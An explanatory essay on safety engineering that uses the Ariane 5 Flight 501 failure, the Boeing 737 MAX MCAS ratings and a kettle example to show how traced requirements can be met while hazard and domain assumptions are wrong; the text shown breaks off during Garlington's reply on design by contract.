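# Accidents where traced requirements were met but hazard assumptions were wrong: Ariane 5 Flight 501, the Boeing 737 MAX, and AI evaluations

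## Traceability, hazard analysis and the assumptions that join them

In safety engineering, traceability means the recorded links from each hazard to the requirements that address it, and from each requirement to the design that satisfies it and the test that verifies it. Engineers keep these records for aircraft, rockets, medical devices and railway signals so that a colleague or regulator can trace any known hazard to the evidence that it was addressed. The list of hazards comes from hazard analysis, the study of what could go wrong, how badly and how often. Both activities rely on assumptions about the world outside the system, such as the path a rocket will fly or the time a pilot will take to react. If one of these assumptions is false, the system can fail even when every link is in place.

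Something close to that happened in two well-documented cases. On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5, a new European launcher, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight (Flight 501), destroying the four scientific satellites on board. Nobody was hurt. Both units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement had shut down while running a function that engineers had kept from the older Ariane 4.

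The other case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which drew on preliminary findings, reported that a false sensor reading on each flight triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) and that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. MCAS was software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail.

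Developers of AI systems now build similar chains. Each starts with a threat model, which states who or what could cause harm with the system and by which steps, and leads to test tasks and then to a decision about release.

### The links in a kettle

An electric kettle shows how the links work. The hazard is that a kettle left alone boils dry, overheats and starts a fire. The requirement is that the kettle stops heating soon after the water boils. In the design, a channel carries steam from the top of the jug to a bimetal strip (two bonded metals that bend when heated), which opens the switch as it bends. For the test, a technician heats the strip to, say, 90 °C on a bench and checks that the switch opens within five seconds.

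Each of the four entries refers to its neighbours. If the factory changes its strip supplier, the engineers can look up which test to repeat and which hazard is involved. If a requirement has no test, they find an empty cell.

None of the entries mentions the lid. Steam reaches the strip only when the lid is shut. If someone leaves it open, the steam drifts off into the kitchen, the strip stays cool and the kettle goes on boiling, with a switch that would pass its bench test that same afternoon. (Many real kettles have a second cut-out under the heating element, which reacts to a dry, hot base and does not depend on the lid.)

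Heating the strip and timing the switch is verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements. Finding out whether people shut the lid is validation, which checks that those requirements, and the assumptions behind them, are right for the real use. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, splits each activity in two. Engineers verify that the program satisfies its specification, and that the specification would satisfy the requirements if the stated facts about the world hold. They validate by asking whether they have found and understood all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts.

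A computer could in principle do both halves of verification if the documents were precise enough, but in practice people do the second half by hand, if at all. Easterbrook says validation is always subjective, because two people may disagree about what is true of the world. That seems a little strong, since a researcher can count how often people leave lids open, for example, though not investigate facts that no one thought to ask about.

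### Assumptions, specifications and requirements

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this structure its best-known form in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", a paper of 1997. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the paper, defines two basic terms. The *environment* is the portion of the real world relevant to the project, and the *machine* is the computer-based machine that the project will build and connect to it. Three kinds of statement then need keeping apart:

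- A requirement, R, describes the environment as somebody wants it to be.
- A specification, S, describes what the machine does at its boundary with the environment, using only things that both sides share, such as sensor readings, pressed buttons and opened switches.
- The domain assumptions, W, describe how the environment behaves whether or not anyone builds the machine.

The relation between them is

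W, S ⊢ R

or in words: from W and S together, one can derive R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to software students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". Looking back on the 1997 paper, Zave writes that where requirements are concerned the environment is more than the most important thing: "it is the only thing".

W is necessary because a requirement usually concerns something the machine cannot sense. The owner of a building wants only authorised people to come in, but a lock cannot detect authority, so it checks a password instead. The designer has to assume that authorised people will remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. Easterbrook points out that this assumption may hold well enough in an office but fail entirely in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. The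 software is the same in both buildings, but whether W is true depends on where and how people use it. An engineer who moves a working design to a new setting may therefore still meet the specification while relying on an assumption that no longer holds.

Easterbrook takes an example from Jackson about reverse thrust, which helps an aircraft slow down after landing but is very dangerous in the air.

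- R: reverse thrust is enabled only when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- W₁: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- W₂: the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Together, S, W₁ and W₂ imply that reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway, and R follows validly from this. An engineer can also test S thoroughly by feeding pulses to the software, stopping them, and checking the output each time in every mode, but none of these tests involves a wet runway.

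On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa aircraft landing at Warsaw touched down very lightly on one set of wheels. The flight computer did not register the touchdown, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook notes that there were several factors, but W₂ was false when the crew needed reverse thrust. Read strictly, R was never broken, since it only forbids reverse thrust away from the runway. The crew needed the converse, that reverse thrust be available whenever the aircraft is rolling, which R does not require. The design would have provided this anyway if W₂ had been true.

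Two things follow from the formula. If the derivation is valid, the machine meets S and R nevertheless fails, then something in W was false, because logic leaves no other possibility. And a test of S cannot reveal the falsehood in advance. In such a test the engineer supplies the inputs at the machine's boundary, so the result is the same whether W is true or false:

P(pass | S, W true) = P(pass | S, W false)

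Passing a test against the specification therefore doesn't make the assumptions in W any more or less likely to be true. A trial of the whole system in real surroundings can also show that W is false, but only in the conditions the testers chose. If they always fill a kettle and close its lid, a thousand successful trials won't show what happens when someone leaves it empty or open.

### How civil aviation builds its chain

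Aircraft makers use an unusually explicit version of the chain. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an acceptable way of building it in an advisory circular, though manufacturers may propose other methods. The method in the current edition, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), starts with a functional hazard assessment (FHA). Early in the design, engineers list the ways in which each function of the airplane and its systems can fail or misbehave, and rate the severity of each resulting "failure condition". They rely largely on judgement and service experience. The severity rating determines how often the manufacturer may allow the condition to occur.

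| Rating | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, or significantly more work for the crew | Remote | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; a crew too burdened to be relied on; or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
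| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

Conditions with no effect on safety have no limit, and the figure for minor ones is only a reference value that nobody has to calculate. Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

Suppose that all the airplanes of one type together fly ten million hours a year. At the limit for its class, a major condition would occur about a hundred times a year, a hazardous one about once a year, and a catastrophic one about once a century. So if engineers rate a failure "major" when its true effect is catastrophic, they may allow it to occur up to ten thousand times too often without breaking any rule on frequency.

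The strictest figure has a history. In the 1960s, FAA recounts, the British authority certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. When analysing every hazard against the combined total proved impractical, the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

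10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The number contains two estimates that nobody derived from the airplane in question. The FAA defends keeping the number by arguing that decades of service have shown that the resulting level of safety is acceptable. It adds that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The rating also determines how much analysis a condition needs. For a minor condition, the FHA and an appraisal of the design and its installation are usually enough. For a major one, a qualitative argument or the service record of a closely similar system may be enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed, often quantitative analysis, using tools such as the fault tree, in which analysts start from the condition and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The last main step for each system is the system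 safety assessment (SSA), which the manufacturer submits to show that the finished system meets the safety requirements set by its hazard ratings. The FAA expects the written analysis to trace the work leading to its conclusions, give the basis for each rating and support any assumptions.

Boeing's assessments of the 737 MAX followed an earlier edition, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988). It names only three classes (minor, major and catastrophic) and treats what is now "hazardous" as the severe end of "major". European regulators had kept "hazardous" as a separate class. According to the NTSB, Boeing's own scale for the MAX also included it, so the difference between the editions does not by itself explain any rating.

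A wrong domain assumption can affect the first step of this chain, the severity rating. To rate a failure as major rather than catastrophic, engineers often have to judge whether the crew will notice it and deal with it in time. The FAA lets them count on the crew if the warning is recognizable and the necessary action is reasonable. It does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error, so the analysis treats the pilots' response as either working or not, while engineers calculate the failure rates of sensors and actuators to an order of magnitude. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time when it rated unintended MCAS activation "major". The design, procedures and training then had to meet the requirements for a major hazard, and engineers checked them against those requirements in the SSA.

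A false assumption at this point leaves a gap between S and R and also lowers the standard that S has to meet, and every later check uses the lowered standard. The FAA acknowledges in its current guidance that an analysis is "only as accurate as the assumptions, data, and analytical techniques it uses". Engineers should state and justify their critical assumptions. Where they cannot validate one, they should add margin or show that the conclusion still holds if the assumption is somewhat wrong. The FAA lists checking that a crew will recognise a warning among its "verification activities", but this is validation in the sense used above, because it establishes a fact about people.

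### Missing links, false ticks and false assumptions

A chain of this sort can break in three ways, and the remedies differ.

A link may be missing because the kettle's makers list the fire hazard but write no requirement for it, or write one and never test it. Someone who knows nothing about kettles can find this fault by looking for empty cells in the record. A hazard that nobody listed is harder to find, because the record starts from the list of hazards and so has no empty cell for it. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA convened a panel of its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In the covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chairman wrote that compliance with every applicable regulation and standard "does not necessarily ensure safety". He reasoned that regulations and standards may not address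 every scenario, which means that the rules themselves may have missing links.

A link may also be ticked without valid evidence because the technician tested last year's strip, misread the stopwatch, or signed the form without running the test. An auditor who repeats the test on the right part will catch this.

The link between a hazard and a requirement may also be sound while the assumption under it is false. The kettle's hazard is listed, the requirement addresses it, and the switch opens at 90 °C within five seconds every time it is tested. The kettle still boils dry because the lid was open. More testing of the switch or a closer reading of the record would not reveal the problem, since every entry is correct. Someone has to observe how people use kettles in their kitchens. The Ariane and 737 MAX losses were mainly failures of this kind, although in both cases there were also tests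 that nobody ran.

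## How a requirement kept from Ariane 4 shut down Ariane 5's guidance units

Soon after the Flight 501 accident, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an independent board of nine people, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference systems (SRIs), which measured the rocket's attitude and movement.

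Searchers found both SRIs in the mangrove swamp and savanna east of the launch pad in Kourou, French Guiana. The one that stopped last was especially useful because the rocket could transmit failure details only from the unit that stopped first. Engineers read out the memories of both units and checked the program code. They also ran the SRI software on a computer using the actual flight's trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Inquiry Board considered the technical causes established "beyond reasonable doubt".

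### From lift-off to break-up

Each SRI had its own computer, which calculated angles and velocities from the signals of laser gyroscopes and accelerometers fixed to the rocket's body. It sent the results over a data bus to the main on-board computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. The two SRIs had identical hardware and software and ran in parallel, one as the active unit and the other as a backup. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it immediately switched to the backup, provided the backup was working.

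The times below count from H0, the command to ignite the main engine.

| Seconds from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The SRIs enter flight mode, and a 50-second timer for their alignment function starts |
| 0 | Main engine ignition |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup SRI stops |
| about 0.05 later | The active SRI stops for the same reason |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
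| 47 | The alignment function would have ended |

When the active SRI stopped, it sent a diagnostic bit pattern over the data bus, and the main computer processed it as flight data. Interpreted this way, the pattern indicated a large attitude error that had not occurred, so the main computer commanded a large correction. The booster nozzles swung to their extreme position, and the main engine's nozzle followed. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the aerodynamic loads tore the boosters from the main stage. The separation triggered the self-destruct system, as designed, about 4 km up and 1 km from the pad.

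The misread data caused the rocket to break up so abruptly, but the mission would probably have failed anyway. The Inquiry Board judged that the loss was inevitable once both SRIs had stopped, because the rocket could no longer obtain correct attitude information.

### A number too large for 16 bits

Both units stopped while converting a number. The software calculated a quantity called BH, for "horizontal bias", as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold values up to roughly 10³⁰⁸. It then converted BH to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different patterns, which the format divides between negative numbers and the rest, so the converted value had to satisfy

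−32,768 ≤ BH ≤ 32,767

A value of 32,000 converts without trouble, but 40,000 is too large for a signed 16-bit integer. (These numbers are illustrative, as the public report does not give the value that BH reached.) A processor that kept only the lowest 16 bits would turn it into 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, which looks like an ordinary number but has the wrong sign. The SRI's processor instead raised an "operand error". This is an exception, a signal that the program has met a condition it cannot handle normally. Engineers had protected some similar conversions with extra code, but not this one.

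BH was related to the horizontal velocity that the SRI sensed, and its purpose was to indicate how precisely the unit was aligned. A rocket on the pad isn't moving, so any horizontal velocity that its instruments register there is a sign of error. After lift-off, the same reading mostly reflects the rocket's flight. Popular accounts often treat BH as the rocket's sideways speed. Examples include Gleick's *Sometimes a Bug Is More Than a Nuisance* (1996), written for the *New York Times Magazine*, and a talk that the computer scientist Gérard Berry gave in Paris four months after the accident (Berry 1996, *Logiciels*). Berry even remarks that the horizontal velocity was of no use to anybody, which is true of BH but would be a strange thing to say about a rocket's actual velocity.

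### Why the alignment function was still running

Before an inertial unit can navigate, its alignment software must find the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. This takes 45 minutes or more and works only if the launcher stands still at a known position. During flight, the software processes real movement as sensor error, so its results are meaningless.

Ariane 4 nevertheless flew with the function running because of a requirement about the last seconds of the countdown. Its SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before zero. Five seconds before zero, the launcher began other operations that would take several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two moments, everything else could be ready for another attempt while the guidance unit needed a new alignment. A short launch window might close before the alignment finished.

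More than ten years before Flight 501, engineers working on earlier Arianes required the alignment function to continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode. Ground equipment needed that long to regain full control of the launcher after a hold, and controllers could then restart the countdown without the 45-minute wait. They used this feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

In an ordinary countdown, with no hold, 50 seconds from −9 runs to 41 seconds after zero. The function thus continued for about the first 40 seconds of every flight. Even Ariane 4 had no use for its results by then, since nobody can halt a countdown after the rocket has left. The requirement concerned a pause on the ground, and the operation in flight was a side effect of a timer that lift-off did not cancel. The Inquiry Board thought it questionable to run the function after lift-off even on a launcher that still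 needed the quick restart. According to Berry, people had thought it simpler and safer to let the code run than to stop it. He did not know where that analysis came from, but found it not necessarily stupid. (An instruction to switch something off at the moment of launch can itself go wrong.)

The restart requirement did not apply to Ariane 5, which has a different preparation sequence, but the project kept the function for "commonality" with Ariane 4. The Inquiry Board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well without proof that the change was necessary. Berry reports the same maxim, that you don't touch software that works.

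There are good reasons to leave working code alone. Changing it can introduce new errors, and this code had already flown on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 was a new rocket, so the system changed even though the code stayed the same.

The project's traceability is harder to judge. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collected the explanations of the accident that he had heard and sorted them by profession. The explanation he attributes to requirements engineers is that the alignment code kept running "without satisfying any (traceable) requirement", and that better traceability would have prevented the failure. That is right if the code had to trace back to something Ariane 5 needed. But the project had knowingly kept a requirement for the code from Ariane 4, and the Inquiry Board praised the completeness and traceability of the Ariane 5 documents. An auditor who checked the code against the inherited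 requirement would probably have found a match. To discover the problem, the auditor would also have had to ask what an Ariane 5 countdown needed the function for.

### Why the same code was safe on Ariane 4

The Inquiry Board found that on Ariane 4, BH could not reach the 16-bit limit during the first 40 seconds of flight and stayed below it by an adequate margin. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and follows a different early trajectory, on which horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

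A rough calculation shows how much room this left. Suppose that BH is proportional to horizontal velocity and that the velocity grows steadily from lift-off. On Ariane 5, BH passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it would have reached a fifth of the limit by then, and when the function ended at 40 seconds it would have stood at

32,767 × 1/5 × 40/30 ≈ 8,700

or about 27 per cent of the limit. It would have needed 150 seconds to overflow. A real launcher does not gain horizontal velocity at a constant rate, since it starts out nearly vertical and tips over gradually. If the velocity grows with the square of the time instead, BH on Ariane 4 reaches about 36 per cent of the limit at 40 seconds and overflows at 67. The function is off by then in either case.

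On Flight 501 the function still had about ten seconds to run when BH overflowed.

### A rule written for random hardware faults

The overflow occurred in a calculation that nobody needed, and it shut down both SRIs only because of a rule in the system specification. On any exception, an SRI had to report the failure on the data bus, store the circumstances in permanent memory and shut down its processor. The gyroscopes, accelerometers and processors of both units were in order, and the Inquiry Board describes the units as "still healthy" when they switched off. Restarting an SRI in flight was not feasible because attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

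The rule is sensible if exceptions come from random hardware faults. A processor with a failing component may keep producing plausible but wrong angles, so it is safer to shut it down and switch to the backup. Berry describes a law of space engineering that a failure is not serious if it is detected, and calls this perfectly rational for mechanical parts. The Inquiry Board likewise found that the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures, which a backup can handle.

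Whether a backup helps depends on how closely its failures are tied to those of the first unit:

P(both fail) = P(one fails) × P(the other fails | one has failed)

If each SRI has a one in a thousand chance of a random hardware fault on a given flight, and the faults are independent, the rocket loses both units on one flight in a million. But the two SRIs ran the same program and measured the same motion, so a design error that caused an overflow in one caused an overflow in the other almost at once. Once one unit had failed this way, the chance that the other would fail was close to 1 instead of one in a thousand, so the backup gave almost no protection.

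In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) distinguishes two assumptions that he thinks nobody had stated: that an SRI computer would fail by going silent, and that no more than one would fail. Flight 501 contradicted both, because the active unit sent diagnostic data after its backup had already stopped.

Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, also says that surviving f failures takes f + 1 units if failed units go silent, and 2f + 1 if they may send wrong values, because the correct units must then outnumber the faulty ones. Ariane 5 had two units, enough to survive one failure only if the failed unit went silent. He concedes that a third would not have saved this flight, since three copies of the same program would overflow together. Designers must either prove that the shared design contains no such error or build the units differently from one another.

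The Inquiry Board traced the stop rule to a view that software "should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault", and favoured the opposite presumption. It recommended allowing no sensor to stop sending its best available data, switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, and running only necessary software during flight. In *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement issued with the findings, ESA committed to switching off or inhibiting alignment after lift-off and to no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

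Either change would probably have saved Flight 501. In a later essay, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann argues more narrowly that the accident had a single root cause, that nobody had captured the fact that Ariane 5 needs no alignment after lift-off. The engineers had in effect built a guidance unit for an imaginary rocket halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. He points out that flights 502 and 503 flew with the alignment function disabled after lift-off, so fixing the overflow in its code could not have contributed to their success.

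He is right about the repair, but "single" seems too strong. With alignment off but the stop rule still in force, any other exception in the shared software could have shut down both SRIs again. With a different rule, the units could have kept sending attitude data after the overflow.

### Which requirements the units met

The distinction between domain assumptions (W), specification (S) and requirement (R) helps to sort this out. Here the machine is the guidance software. Its environment includes the rocket, the trajectory and the hardware on which the software runs. For the overflow, the three parts are roughly these:

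- R: the rocket has correct attitude data throughout the flight.
- S: the SRI software calculates attitude, runs the alignment function for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, and converts BH to a 16-bit integer.
- W: during those 50 seconds, the rocket's motion keeps BH between −32,768 and 32,767.

This W held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. Programmers cannot establish it from their code. Le Lann calls the range of BH a matter of "pure Physics" because it depends on how fast the launcher moves sideways, so someone who knew the launcher had to supply it.

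For the stop rule, R is the same and the other two parts change:

- S: on any exception, an SRI reports the failure, stores the details and stops, and the main computer switches to the other SRI if that one is working.
- W: exceptions come from random hardware faults, which hardly ever affect both units at once.

This assumption was already false for Ariane 4, whose guidance software contained the same unprotected conversion and so could already raise exceptions. But Ariane 4's trajectory kept BH within range, and no Ariane 4 flight using this type of SRI failed in this way. Its good record was therefore weak evidence for the stop rule, because BH never overflowed on those flights.

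Set against what happened on the day, the requirements come out as follows.

| Requirement | Outcome on Flight 501 |
|---|---|
| Run alignment for 50 seconds after flight mode starts | Met for about 40 seconds, until the units stopped |
| Stop the processor on any exception | Met by both units |
| Switch to the backup SRI if it is working | Never applied, as the backup had already stopped |
| Allow a quick restart after a late countdown hold | Not needed on Ariane 5 |
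| Provide correct attitude data throughout the flight | Not met |

Le Lann concludes that the SRI software met its specification, and that the faults lay in how engineers had captured the requirements and sized the system. The Inquiry Board blames "specification and design errors in the software". The two accounts differ less than their wording suggests, because the Board also says that the supplier was only following the specification when it made the processor stop.

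Le Lann argues that "software error" is the wrong label by imagining the same conversion built into a dedicated chip with the same 16-bit limit. The flight would still have failed, and investigators would have called it a hardware design error. This is a fair point about the label, but it does not excuse leaving BH unprotected, which was a design decision whether the conversion ran in software or hardware.

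The last row of the table also needs qualifying. Le Lann infers from the Inquiry Board's report that nobody had written an explicit requirement for continuous attitude data, with a stated model of how SRIs fail and a permitted probability of losing them all. If he is right, Flight 501 broke a requirement that everyone took for granted and no test could have cited.

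## Why Ariane 5's specification, tests and reviews missed the fault

The overflow that shut down both SRIs should have been easy to find on the ground. It happened in normal operation on the planned flight path, without an earlier fault, and any test engineer would have noticed a complete shutdown. Garlington, a developer of flight-control software for fighter aircraft, makes this point in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). One run of the real software on Ariane 5's trajectory would have revealed the overflow. Engineers analysed the code, tested the units, simulated whole flights and held reviews at every level, but never did this run.

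### Seven variables at risk, four protected

Engineers analysed every operation in the code that could raise an exception and found seven variables that could cause an operand error. They added protection to four of them. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because every extra check takes processor time and the project had capped the workload of the SRI's computer at 80 per cent.

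A workload limit is reasonable for a computer that must deliver fresh data on a fixed schedule, since spare capacity makes late results less likely. Le Lann asks why the limit was 80 per cent and what anyone had proved about it, but the public findings contain no answer to either question.

The engineers argued that each of the three unprotected variables was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Inquiry Board found this reasoning faulty for BH. It saw no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values BH might take if the alignment function kept running after lift-off. The engineers' conclusion held for Ariane 4, but they had not done the calculation that would have shown why. Doing that calculation with Ariane 5's trajectory would have revealed the overflow.

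Project partners at several contractual levels jointly decided to leave BH unprotected. The investigators found no reference to the reason in the source code, so someone reading it later would have seen four protected variables and three unprotected ones, with no explanation of the difference. The Inquiry Board describes the assumption behind the decision as "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers by the amount of documentation.

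Two of the inquiry board's fourteen recommendations address this. Under R12, engineers should give justification documents the same attention as code and find better ways to keep the two consistent. Under R5, they should identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification about the values that equipment supplies, and check these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

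### A specification without a trajectory

An engineer needed to know how fast Ariane 5 would gain horizontal velocity in order to judge BH's margin, but the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the SRI's requirements and specification. The Inquiry Board does not explain why. Garlington infers that they assumed the flight profiles of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 were not significantly different, which is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

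The SRI's system specification left out both Ariane 5's trajectory and the operational restrictions that resulted from how the SRI was built, such as the largest BH that the software could convert. The Inquiry Board thought that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that it would have helped to identify the conflict with the trajectory.

Recommendation R10 is to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. Recommendation R4 is to hold a separate review of the software in each item of equipment, and to make all restrictions on use explicit to the reviewers.

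### Tests of the unit and simulations of the flight

Engineers qualified the flight control system at four levels: individual equipment, the main computer's software, the assembled stages, and the whole system. At each level they were supposed to check what they could not check at the previous one, so that the four levels together would cover everything.

Engineers tested the inertial reference system (SRI) rigorously, under environmental conditions harsher than those they expected on Ariane 5. But no test took the unit through Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. A test bench cannot reproduce a launcher's large accelerations, but engineers can simulate the flight by turning the unit on a table while feeding it artificial accelerometer signals calculated from the predicted flight. According to the Inquiry Board, such a test would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran it mainly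 because the specification did not include the trajectory, so the testers had no such requirement to check the unit against.

The industrial architect, the company responsible for the launcher as a whole, had another chance to find the fault at its simulation facility. Its engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, in which the main computer's steering commands changed the motion of a simulated rocket, and the new motion changed the sensor data that the computer received. They simulated the normal trajectory, disturbed trajectories and equipment failures. Much of the equipment in the loop was real, but software models replaced both SRIs. The engineers used a real SRI only in simpler tests of the wiring and of communication over the data bus.

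The original plan had been different. The project had considered two ways to connect real SRIs. Engineers could mount them on a table that turns about three axes and simulate only the accelerometer signals, which is accurate but expensive, or they could simulate the gyroscope signals as well, which is cheaper. Either way, the complete SRI software would have run. The project chose the cheaper method, then abandoned it in 1992 for four reasons:

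- The SRIs should count as fully qualified after the equipment tests.
- The main computer's navigation depends critically on precise SRI measurements, and the facility's electronics could not produce test signals of that precision.
- Engineers can simulate an SRI's failures only with a model, not with the real unit.
- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which would complicate the connection and might reduce precision further.

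The Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought they missed part of the purpose of a system test, which is to show that the whole system works for the particular application. Engineers could demonstrate precision separately, by analysis and computer simulation. Finding the overflow did not require great precision, because a slightly inaccurate signal would have made BH overflow a little earlier or later, but still before the alignment function ended.

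The first reason seems the weakest. The Inquiry Board allows engineers to replace real equipment with a simulator only after carefully checking that the earlier tests covered everything they should have. The earlier tests had left out the trajectory, so by relying on them, engineers left the same gap in the system simulations.

The third reason holds for failures that engineers have already thought of. They can program a model to stop sending data halfway through the flight and check that the main computer switches to the backup. But a model fails only in the ways engineers program it to, and people who thought BH could not overflow would have had no reason to include that failure. The real software would have failed even if nobody had anticipated it.

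R2 therefore asks for a test facility with as much real equipment as is technically feasible, and for complete simulations before any mission. Le Lann would rather have engineers prove the design correct before they build it. He says they would have to test an integrated system for dozens of years to reach the reliability that space agencies specify, and that projects cut testing to fit their budgets. This is a good argument about rare faults, but the overflow would have appeared on the first test run. He also observes that setting up the test requires the same knowledge as a proof. In this case, both required a prediction of the flight.

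### Reviews of complete and traceable documents

The Inquiry Board calls reviews "the overriding means of preventing failures". Ariane 5's reviews involved all the major partners and outside experts, and reviews in a programme of this size resolve thousands of problems. But the reviewers did not fully analyse the limitations of the SRI software or realise that the tests could not expose them. They also overlooked what might happen if the alignment function ran in flight. The Board considers the review process a contributory factor in the failure, though it acknowledges that design errors of this type are not easy to detect.

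The chairman praised the "completeness and traceability of documents", and disorderly paperwork was not the problem. His praise is slightly at odds with the missing justification in the source code, but both observations can be correct, since a well-ordered archive may contain a reason that is not referenced at the line of code that depends on it.

R9 proposes the biggest change to how reviews are done. It recommends that people from outside the project help review specifications, code and justification documents, and that reviewers "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". For BH, a reviewer who checked only that verifications had been made would have confirmed that engineers had analysed the unprotected variables and that the partners had agreed on the result. To consider the substance of the argument, the reviewer would also have had to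 ask how large the margin was, and on which trajectory.

The four checks on Ariane 5 were far from independent, so they gave less protection than four independent checks would have. If independent checks each missed one fault in ten, all four would miss only one in ten thousand. But the people who analysed the code used no trajectory data, and those who tested the equipment had none in their specification. The simulation team relied on the equipment tests, and the reviewers accepted the coverage of both the tests and the simulations. The omission of trajectory data therefore weakened every check, much as one design error stopped both SRIs.

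### The dispute over the root cause

Engineers and computer scientists argued for years about which discipline was to blame. Nuseibeh reports that programmers pointed to the unprotected conversion, designers to the decision to plan only for random hardware faults, test engineers to the missing tests, and project managers to poor processes. He calls all these interpretations valid, along with the requirements engineers' complaint about traceability. (A colleague of his remarked that the people making these claims were researchers, and that practitioners were much less enthusiastic about accepting blame.)

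The official findings do not fully support the managers' version. According to that version, nobody from outside the project took part in reviewing specifications, code and rationale documents, and the code was frequently inconsistent with its documentation. The Inquiry Board recommends including outside participants and making the code and documentation more consistent, but it does not report that outside participants were absent or that the code and documentation were inconsistent. It also mentions outside experts in the review process.

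#### An unstated precondition

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blame a "reuse specification error", after ruling out incompetence, management, the programming language, design, implementation and testing. The project had reused a ten-year-old module that could work only if the horizontal bias fitted into 16 bits, and the code did not state this condition anywhere.

Their remedy is design by contract, a method that Meyer built into his programming language, Eiffel. Each routine has a precondition, which must be true when other code calls it, and a postcondition, which the routine then guarantees. For the conversion they propose the precondition

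horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias

This places a domain assumption (W) next to the code that relies on it, so the assumption stays with the code when engineers move it to another rocket. Jézéquel and Meyer think the method would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because any competent quality team would have checked every call against its precondition.

The missing justification and the missing declaration of limits support their diagnosis, but their defence of the design is less convincing. They say that the analysis used to justify leaving the variable unprotected was right for Ariane 4, but only its conclusion was right, because nobody had worked out BH's values after lift-off. They also say that nothing caught the exception, but the SRI responded to it as its specification required, by stopping.

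Enforcing a contract during the flight would have ended the mission in the same way as the overflow. If a precondition check fails while the program is running, the program raises an exception, and under the stop rule any exception shut down an SRI. Jézéquel and Meyer expected engineers to switch such checks off in flight to save processor time, so their case for contracts rests on reviews and ground tests.

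#### Garlington's reply

Garlington argues that design by contract was neither sufficient nor necessary to save the rocket. For a precondition to help in a review, five things had to go right:

1. A programmer writes it, and writes it correctly.
2. The reviewers have the expertise to judge it.
3. They read the code instead of relying on other documents.
4. They examine this precondition properly among all the others.
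5. They have the information about Ariane 5 that shows it to be false.

He first objects that the proposed precondition applies to an integer, whereas the overflow happened while the software was converting a floating-point number to an integer. The precondition also sets no lower limit, so it would allow a negative number too far below zero to convert.

If each step has an 80 per cent chance of going right once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence succeeds about a third of the time:

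0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that "probably" is a strong claim. For success to be more likely than failure, each step would need about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding.

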